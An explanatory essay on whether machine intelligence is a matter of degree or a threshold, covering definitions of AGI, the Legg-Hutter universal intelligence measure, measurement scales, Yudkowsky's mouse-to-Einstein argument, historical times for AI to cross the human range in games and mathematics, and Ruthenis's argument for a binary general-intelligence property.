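# Is machine intelligence a matter of degree or a threshold, and when does AI surpass humans?

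## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem or designing a poster. Researchers disagree about whether machine intelligence is a matter of degree. On the spectrum view, it is, and a system never changes in kind as it becomes more intelligent. On the threshold view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and acquiring it changes the kind of things the system can do. A third group denies that a single scale fits machines. The disagreement matters for forecasting because the date at which AI matches or exceeds people depends partly on what a forecaster means by "matching people".

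Two results from November 2026 show the difficulty. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

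Earlier that month Anthropic had launched a new version of the model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company reports that the model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The same model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index*, so its work fell short of the human professional's on more than half of the projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on office tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

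People can agree on every fact above and still disagree about whether AI has surpassed humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes an earlier disagreement of this kind. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model, a system that learns to predict text. Critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

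### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether AI has surpassed humans may be asking any of these:

- Is the underlying ability graded, or does a system simply have it or lack it?
- Is it one ability or many?
- Do its effects on the world arrive gradually or suddenly?

An answer to one of them does not fix the answers to the others.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place machine intelligence on a continuum in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study. They still use a term for human-level systems, but explain that on a continuum its boundary need not be precise. The boundary is like the temperature at which a doctor diagnoses a fever. The doctor needs a cut-off, but nothing special happens in the body at that exact reading. Water, by contrast, changes in kind at its freezing point, and the threshold view holds that general intelligence also changes in kind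 at some point. Naming a level on the scale does not commit a researcher to that view.

Whether intelligence is one ability or many is a separate question, so a person can accept that it comes in degrees and still reject a single scale. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats intelligence as graded but also as a space with many dimensions, where a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions. In this view, one system can have more memory than another but be worse at planning, and neither is more intelligent overall until someone decides how much each ability counts.

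Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single general factor called *g*. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

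An AI system's effects on the world depend on more than its abilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a system can do, its deployment in real organisations, and the transformation of society. Even if a laboratory crossed a threshold tomorrow, firms would still have to buy the system, trust it and reorganise work around it, so a sudden change in ability can have slow effects. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on jasmi.news, compares this to the spread of electricity, which took decades.

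Conversely, ability can grow smoothly while demand for it jumps. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in its October test earned 65% of the available marks on Epoch's work tasks. An employer may have little use for a report that is two-thirds right. If marks rise gradually each year, demand may still jump once the work is good enough to use unaided.

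Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on a system's economic effects rather than its abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several in *AGI*. One requires an AI system to generate $100 billion in profits, and another requires world economic output to grow by 10% a year. A machine could have every ability its makers hoped for and still meet neither definition for years because of competition, regulation or slow adoption by customers.

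### Narrow AI, general AI and the origin of "AGI"

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. A general system handles many kinds of task, including some that its builders did not plan for. How general a system is does not determine how well it performs. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser points out that a pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, and that the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

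The phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has two independent origins. The earlier known use is in a paper on military technology, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud was worried about arms races and needed a name for machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle without people. Gubrud's definition requires that the systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They need not be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they can take a person's place.

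Few AI researchers noticed the paper, and the term came up again a few years later, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview published by MIRI. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel remembers it as 2002 or so, and writes that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

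The book's definition differs from Gubrud's in substance. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones that the system did not know about when it was made. Gubrud's 1997 test concerns the jobs a machine can take over, whereas the book's concerns the machine's mind, particularly how it learns. A system that came with every useful skill built in and never learned another might pass Gubrud's test but would fail the book's. People have therefore disagreed about what AGI means for about as long as the term has existed.

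Goertzel avoided the older phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, and because philosophers also use "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He liked the echo of the *g* factor in "AGI" but had doubts about the word "general". He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new label as an attempt to recover AI's original goal after years of work on single tasks, but Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, recalls it as a pejorative that cast everyone else's research as trivial.

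In its loosest current sense, AGI means AI with broad abilities at about human level or above. This definition is loose enough that, in September 2026, OpenAI said AGI may have arrived while other researchers said it had not.

### Human level and superintelligence

"Human-level AI" sounds more definite than AGI, but it is unclear, among other things, what the machine and the person are supposed to share. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any means. A machine can have either without the other. Most of the commonly quoted forecasts are about results.

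The other is the choice of which humans to compare with AI. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, so *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human level" has no fixed reference point. The paper adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, since their competence is fitted to a limited range of tasks. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property. That may be right for mathematical purposes, but for practical ones researchers can stipulate a comparison group. The date at which AI reaches human level then depends on the group they pick.

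Genewein and colleagues count a system as AGI when it reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They also limit the comparison to the people of today, because better tools keep making people more capable. Without some such limit, the comparison would not work, because humans could match a superior machine at any task by first building that machine and then using it.

The first AGI on their definition will exceed people at many tasks on the day it arrives. Present systems are superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and by the time their weakest abilities reach the median, their strongest will be far above it. Gubrud expected something similar in 1997. A machine with human abilities would also work without tiring, and its owners could copy it instead of educating each new one for 20 years. He concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably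 to surpass human capability".

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but it does not qualify because it does nothing else. Genewein and colleagues require more. Their definition is a system that outperforms large groups of experts, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The range between the median person and such a group is very wide, and it includes a machine as good as the leading human expert in every field. Many writers now use "AGI" for the whole range, so their forecasts can differ by decades even if they don't disagree about any technical fact.

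### Benchmarks and forecasts

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Because the tasks stay the same, a rise in the score means that newer models do better on them, but not necessarily at the work those tasks stand for. Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons for this gap. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty at the limit of what earlier AI could do, without considering how people perform, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

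A forecast of AI progress, properly stated, is a probability distribution over dates. If F(t) is the probability that an event has happened by year t, F(t) can only stay level or rise as t increases, and the median is the year at which it reaches 0.5. For example, in a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% probability by 2027 and 50% by 2047, the median. This implies a 40% chance that HLMI arrives between those dates and a 50% chance that it comes later or never.

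A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It is often misread as the year in which the forecaster expects the event. Two forecasters could both have a median of 2040 even if one puts all the probability between 2035 and 2045 while the other gives a 20% chance to the years before 2030 and a 25% chance to the years after 2080. They would give opposite advice to a government deciding what to prepare for by 2030. Genewein and colleagues argue that when growth feeds on itself, small uncertainties about its rate compound so quickly that the median may be of little use for decisions. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median year to report.

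The forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the stated condition that decides whether the event has happened. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI with different criteria, some of which include robotics. The wording of the criterion can determine the result. Suppose two questions were both titled "Will AI surpass humans by the end of 2026?" One resolves yes if AI finds a proof of a conjecture that has stood for a century and independent computer checks confirm it. That question would have resolved yes in November. The other resolves yes if an AI system matches the professional on nine in ten of a fixed set of freelance projects, and Fable 5.2's score is less than half of that.

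Clear criteria would remove only part of the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definitions and information, even if they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

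## Intelligence as a single graded scale

The spectrum view needs a scale that covers every kind of mind, and the best-known attempt to build one is a formula. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) aims to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to a rat, a person and a program, and to express it as one number. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter, who had already worked out a mathematical theory of the ideal learning machine, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence. They noticed that many describe an individual pursuing goals in surroundings it does not fully know. They condensed these definitions into a single sentence, in which intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Their wording leaves open how the agent works inside and does not take people as the standard.

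### The universal intelligence measure

To express that sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each round, an agent chooses an action and its environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits the same pattern.

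The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

with one term in the sum for each environment. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
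- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length has high complexity because no much shorter program produces it.
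- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Almost everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

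Legg and Hutter then rank some agents. One that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents designed to fail. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other. It therefore scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. A version of that program with a longer memory scores higher, and one that also looks two rewards ahead scores higher again. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent of Hutter's, which no computer could run, that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain is fitted to signals from the human senses, so they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher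 than a person.

This ranking is the strongest form of the spectrum view. A single number orders every agent from one that acts at random to the best possible one, and no term in the formula applies only above a particular level. Each successor to the crude program adds a little memory or foresight to what the previous agent could do. Someone who holds the threshold view has to explain where in this sequence a small addition would produce a different kind of agent.

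### How the ranking depends on the weights

A toy case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit program | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two-bit program | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Three-bit program | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |
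| **Plain average** | | **0.33** | **0.67** |

Agent A is perfect in the simplest of three environments and useless in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the simplest and good in the others. The weighted formula gives them the same score, but weighting the environments equally would give B twice A's score.

Changing the length of one program by a single bit can break the tie in either direction. If the program for the middle environment were three bits long, A would lead by 0.5 to 0.4. If the program for the simplest environment were two bits long and the others kept their original lengths, B would lead by 0.4 to 0.25. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very short program. In the theory, the language corresponds to the reference machine (the idealised computer that runs the programs),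 and the definition of intelligence does not specify which machine to use.

A theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect complexity. Any machine of this type can imitate any other by first running a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of anything. That constant hardly matters for very long strings, but in the intelligence measure it appears in an exponent, so a translator of only ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

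Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. "Do nothing" scores well, for example, on a machine that has a very short program for an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts and then gives zero reward for ever. If the program is short enough, this environment dominates the total score. In the same way, they can push AIXI's score close to the minimum by favouring an environment that punishes AIXI's first move and rewards every other. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

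They describe their contrived machines as unnatural, but it is difficult to say what a natural machine would be. One earlier attempt was to average over all machines according to how easily each imitates the others, but the required average does not exist. A rule could require the machine to have a short translator to some standard machine, but then the standard machine would still have to be chosen.

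An agent would score higher than another under any weights if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, since for any agent one can write an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. Evaluators can avoid this result by considering only environments that people care about. But people still do some of those tasks better than AI systems and others worse, so the comparison resembles the one between A and B.

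Another of their constructions bears on the dispute about thresholds. It puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Nobody proposes this as a sensible measure of intelligence, but it shows that the smooth range of scores the spectrum view relies on comes from the choice of tasks and weights, not from the mathematics alone.

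Critics have also attacked the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent with limited experience has to start from some assumption about the world, but that would not show why their weights are better than others.

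### A version that researchers can run

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described building a practical test from the definition as "not straightforward". A test from the same family, which appeared in October 2026 in *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), replaces the idealised computer with a small language model, so the "programs" are hints in ordinary English.

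The test asks a model to continue a sequence. One example begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty depends on how much help a reference model needs to continue the sequence correctly. Each hint that works is scored by adding its information content, in bits, to the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the reference model processes on the way, and the lowest score is the item's difficulty. Each extra bit means twice as much search to find the answer. Because the generator starts from a rule and builds the sequence from it, it can produce questions that no present model can solve, the hardest of which had a difficulty of 380 bits.

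Hernández-Orallo gave the items to 12 models, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. On the fitted curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved two-thirds of items at 129 bits of difficulty and one-third at 190. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same success rates at 69 and 105 bits. In this range, the results fit the spectrum view, since stronger models fail at higher levels of difficulty and the curves have no break.

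The choice of reference model still affects the order. With Alibaba's Qwen3-14B as the reference, Haiku 4.5 ranks ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose curve passes two-thirds at 59 bits. With Microsoft's Phi-4, Flash-Lite ranks ahead, at 71 bits to Haiku's 59, and GPT-5.6 Sol loses its clear lead and ends up level with two Claude models. Part of the change may come from the questions, since Qwen3-14B could certify 51 items and Phi-4 only 38. Under both references, the same models are near the top and the same two tiny ones are at the bottom. The choice of reference model therefore seems to change the order only among models of similar ability.

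### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even if evaluators agreed on the weights, they would need to know what they could conclude from the resulting numbers. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales on this basis, and researchers who measure AI have adopted his classification.

An ordinal scale records only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came second but not how many seconds behind the winner they were. Any relabelling that preserves the order is equally valid. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020) gives the example of squaring every value, which produces an equally valid ordinal scale with very different gaps.

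On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Fahrenheit temperature is the usual example. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) points out that 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. In Celsius, the same two temperatures are −6.7 and −12.2, and their ratio is no longer two. A ratio scale has equal intervals and a true zero, so ratios stay the same when the unit changes. Length, mass and temperature in kelvins are examples.

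"Twice as intelligent" has a meaning only on a ratio scale. "A small gap" needs at least an interval scale, because a researcher can stretch or shrink any gap on an ordinal one. Most measures of the mind do not clearly qualify even as interval scales. Stevens wrote that psychological measurement "aspires to create interval scales, and it sometimes succeeds" (quoted in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, 2022). *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes a typical AI capability score as an interval measure with an arbitrary zero. Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, produces scores of this kind. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model that scores 100 is not twice as capable as one that scores 50.

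*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should aim for ratio scales, and rates questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability they demand. The ratings are whole numbers whose order is clearer than their spacing. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked the spacing against human performance. On the original scales, each step up was assumed to divide the share of the world's population who would succeed by ten. Romero and colleagues found that a step divides it by about 32 for "volume", roughly the amount of material a task involves, and by about five for knowledge. For comprehension, a step made hardly any difference. A system one level above a person in two abilities may therefore be far ahead in one and barely ahead in the other.

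These figures are rough because nobody has tested a sample of the whole world. Romero and colleagues asked language models to extrapolate from existing test results. Where they could check this method against real totals, it did very well on one set of reasoning questions and much less well on international school tests.

Ratios of scores on the universal intelligence measure depend on how the environments are weighted, even though the measure has a true zero (no expected reward in any environment). In the toy case, B scores the same as A, but it would score 5.2 times as much if the weights ran in the opposite order, from 1/8 up to 1/2. Hernández-Orallo proposes bits as units of a ratio scale, but someone could report the search effort itself instead of its logarithm. The models would keep the same order, but a lead of 60 bits would become a factor of about a billion billion. Whether that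 lead is large therefore depends on whether the user cares about bits or effort.

### Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein

A well-known argument about the speed of AI progress rests on the size of the gaps between levels of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, says that intelligence seems in everyday life to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people only deal with other people. He draws a longer line that starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost touching, and continues far to the right towards imagined minds the size of planets. Yudkowsky treats intelligence here as a matter of degree. The expectation that AI will cross the human range quickly comes from the short distance between the village idiot and Einstein, and doesn't require a change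 in kind.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A single line can hold mice, chimpanzees, people and machines.
2. On that line the least and the most able humans are very close together compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to a human.
3. Distance on the line reflects the effort needed to build a machine that covers it.
4. Progress in AI does not slow down when it reaches the human range.

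AI will therefore spend a long time below human level and then pass quickly through the whole human range. Scott Alexander illustrates this in his Slate Star Codex blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

The claim that humans are close together on the scale rests mainly on anatomy. Yudkowsky observes that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and argues that their brain designs differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A reader commenting in Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* notes that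 mice have the same three structures, so the reasoning would put the mouse beside Einstein too. Shared brain structures are evidence of common descent and design, but they do not show how far apart two brains are in intelligence.

Alexander tried to quantify the differences in intelligence between species and ran into the problem of units. He used the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size and which he regards as a weak stand-in for intelligence. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by subtraction (5 points against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of 3 against 5). The data give no reason to prefer either method.

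Measures of human performance disagree in a similar way. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is wide relative to the range below it. It cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored nothing while one person scored 100. By contrast, a commenter in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of 1,000 people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, and often found that they differed by a factor of only two or three. Both sets of measurements are correct, but neither gives the width of the human range on a scale that also includes mice.

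The link between distance and engineering effort is weaker still. AI Impacts explains that similar brains can perform very differently because every generation introduces new harmful mutations, however hard it was for evolution to arrive at the design. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that a random extra part would improve it. A brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that an engineer who had built the equivalent of a brain-dead person's brain had nearly built a healthy one. AI Impacts therefore warns that the spread of human ability provides very little evidence about the likely pace of AI progress. This warning applies as much to its own evidence for a wide human range as to Yudkowsky's argument for a narrow one.

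### How long machines took to cross the human range

The history of AI offers a more direct test, since it shows how long programs took to progress from the level of a poor human player to that of the best. According to an overview by AI Impacts, chess programs took about 40 years to climb from 1300 to 2800 on the Elo scale, Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and checkers (English draughts) programs took about 40 years to go from a respectable amateur's level to world class. Within chess, distances on the Elo scale are meaningful because they predict results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the available points, whether the two are beginners or masters.

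AI Impacts later re-examined the games and mostly found longer times. The chess graph behind the forty-year figure appears to date from before 1993, so its final stretch is a projection. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) instead starts with a 1957 program whose estimated rating was 800, a beginner's level, and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any human has held. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) counts from some time before 1987 to 2017. Two other AI Impacts pages from 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, cover checkers and a strategy video game.

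| Game | Years from first program to beginner level | Years from beginner to the level of the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) |
| Checkers | about 4 | about 38 (1956–1994) |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21, to high professional level |

In all four games, programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took decades to match the champions. They spent more years within the human range than below it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's spacing implies.

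The dates are approximate. AI Impacts could not find a clear source for early chess ratings and calls its data on checkers somewhat unreliable. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which tried to date such crossings in other fields, adds that developers test some programs only against experts, so nobody records when those programs passed the average person. Even if the dates are off by a few years, the interval is still roughly four decades.

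A better defense of the line is that games are a poor test of it. A mouse cannot play chess at all. The scale for chess ability begins where a creature can follow the rules, so it leaves out most of the stretch below humans that Yudkowsky thinks is long. Alexander suggests that human brains may also be badly suited to chess. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a few operations a second on a machine capable of billions. If people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, weak players may be close to the worst possible play, and the human range in chess will look wide for reasons that do not apply to abilities such as sight.

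How quickly AI appears to cross the human range also depends on where the measurement starts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess and Go to a superhuman standard in hours of play against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not count this, because other programs had reached the level of a weak human player decades earlier. That seems right for judging when a field's best system will pass the best humans, but the hours are the relevant figure for how long one new system might stay within the human range while it learns. Even when measured from the earlier programs, the end of a crossing can be quick. Alexander wrote that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game. By March 2016, AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

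Programs have crossed the range of human skill much faster in some tasks outside games. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

AI improved at a similar speed in competition mathematics. The MATH benchmark, released in 2021, consists of problems from American school competitions. In a small human trial, a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got about 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model in the initial tests got about 7%. One model passed the student's score in 2022, and others passed the medallist's in 2024. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard on that summer's Olympiad problems, which were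 too new to have been in the training data.

These intervals cover a different range from the chess figures, because the doctoral student was far from a beginner and the two years from 40% to 90% leave out the lower part of the human range. Even so, going from 7% to beyond the medallist took about three years, while a comparable improvement in chess took decades. Yudkowsky's expectation fits mathematics since 2021 well but does not fit the board games at all. This may be because chess programs improved through work on chess, whereas the recent models gained from a far larger investment in general-purpose systems. AI Impacts allowed for such a difference, noting that most of its cases were board games and that general intelligence might behave differently.

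AI crossed the human range quickly in mathematics, but that is only one subject. Alexander raised the possibility that machines don't linger in a human range. They may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that their average falls between the worst and best human for years. He notes that people could still beat computers at certain aspects of chess long after Deep Blue's victory. If AI as a whole is uneven in this way, how long it stays in the human range depends on how much each ability counts towards the average. An evaluator who gives most of the weight to proving theorems would say that AI left the range by 2026, while one who gives most of it to freelance projects would say that AI is still within it.

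## General intelligence as a property a system has or lacks

On the threshold view, how a system works matters more than its average score over many tasks, because two systems with similar scores may work differently, and perhaps only one of them has the mechanism that lets people learn almost anything. Thane Ruthenis, who works on making advanced AI pursue the goals that people intend, states the view in full in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Some researchers, Yudkowsky among them, expect ordinary trial and error to fail once AGI arrives, and Ruthenis traces this expectation to the belief that "the general-intelligence property is binary". According to this belief, a system with the property is qualitatively more capable than any system without it and works differently inside, and systems without it cannot do truly transformative work.

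Yudkowsky treats intelligence as graded when he draws a line from mouse to Einstein, and he also writes of AIs "more general" than humans. Ruthenis, who does not claim to speak for him, considers this mostly a difference of wording. On the threshold view, every mind that has the general mechanism has the same one, but the mechanism has more memory, computing power and control over the mind's workings in some minds than in others.

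### Turing-completeness

Ruthenis's main example of an all-or-nothing capability is Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, with enough memory and time, it can carry out every calculation that any computer can.

A machine that checks whether the brackets in a formula match must keep track of how many are open. With 100 internal states and no other memory, it can count fewer than 100 open brackets, so it can't check formulas nested more deeply than that. Doubling the number of states roughly doubles the depth it can handle, but some limit always remains. Adding an endless strip of paper on which the machine can write, erase and reread marks removes the limit. With the right rules, such a machine can do everything else a computer can do, including imitate any other computer.

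There is no higher level to reach after that. More memory and better programs make a computer more useful, but no machine that known physics allows can compute something that a Turing-complete one cannot. (Real computers have limited memory, so they meet the definition only if one ignores that limit.)

Ruthenis draws a second analogy, to probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty has to follow those rules. While Turing-completeness shows that a capability can be all or nothing, this analogy suggests that some capabilities can work in only one way.

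### The argument for a threshold

The argument from these analogies to general intelligence has four steps:

1. Some capabilities are all or nothing.
2. Human thought is universal in a similar sense to a Turing-complete computer. People can form an idea of any mathematical object, and can group many objects into a new one, as when a chess player sees a series of moves as a strategy. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, people can in principle understand anything in it. Limited memory gets in the way, but pen and paper help, so the limit is one of quantity.
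3. Any capable agent needs this universality. The world is larger than the agent's mind, so the agent has to work with simplified descriptions of it. Each level of description has its own rules (a ball does not behave like the particles in it), and the agent cannot know in advance what the rules of the next level will be. It must therefore be able to model anything.
4. Every generally capable agent therefore has the same kind of generality as people, and a system without it differs from them in kind.

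Ruthenis's evidence for the second step is that nobody has yet found anything that people cannot model. If people were not universal, we might see octopuses clearly benefit from actions in ways no human could explain. A commenter, cfoster0, replied that animals and the universe were incomprehensible to people at first. In this account, people came to understand them by pooling observations, ideas and instruments over many generations, without crossing any threshold in the brain. The lack of counterexamples is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a problem permanently beyond human understanding might seem to us like any other unsolved problem.

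The third step supports a weaker conclusion than universality. A bee's world is also larger than its mind, yet the bee copes with a few built-in routines. Ruthenis would answer that a bee is not generally capable. But then the step amounts to the claim that an agent able to cope with any environment must be able to model any environment, which is close to true by definition. It leaves open whether an agent that copes with most environments needs the same mechanism.

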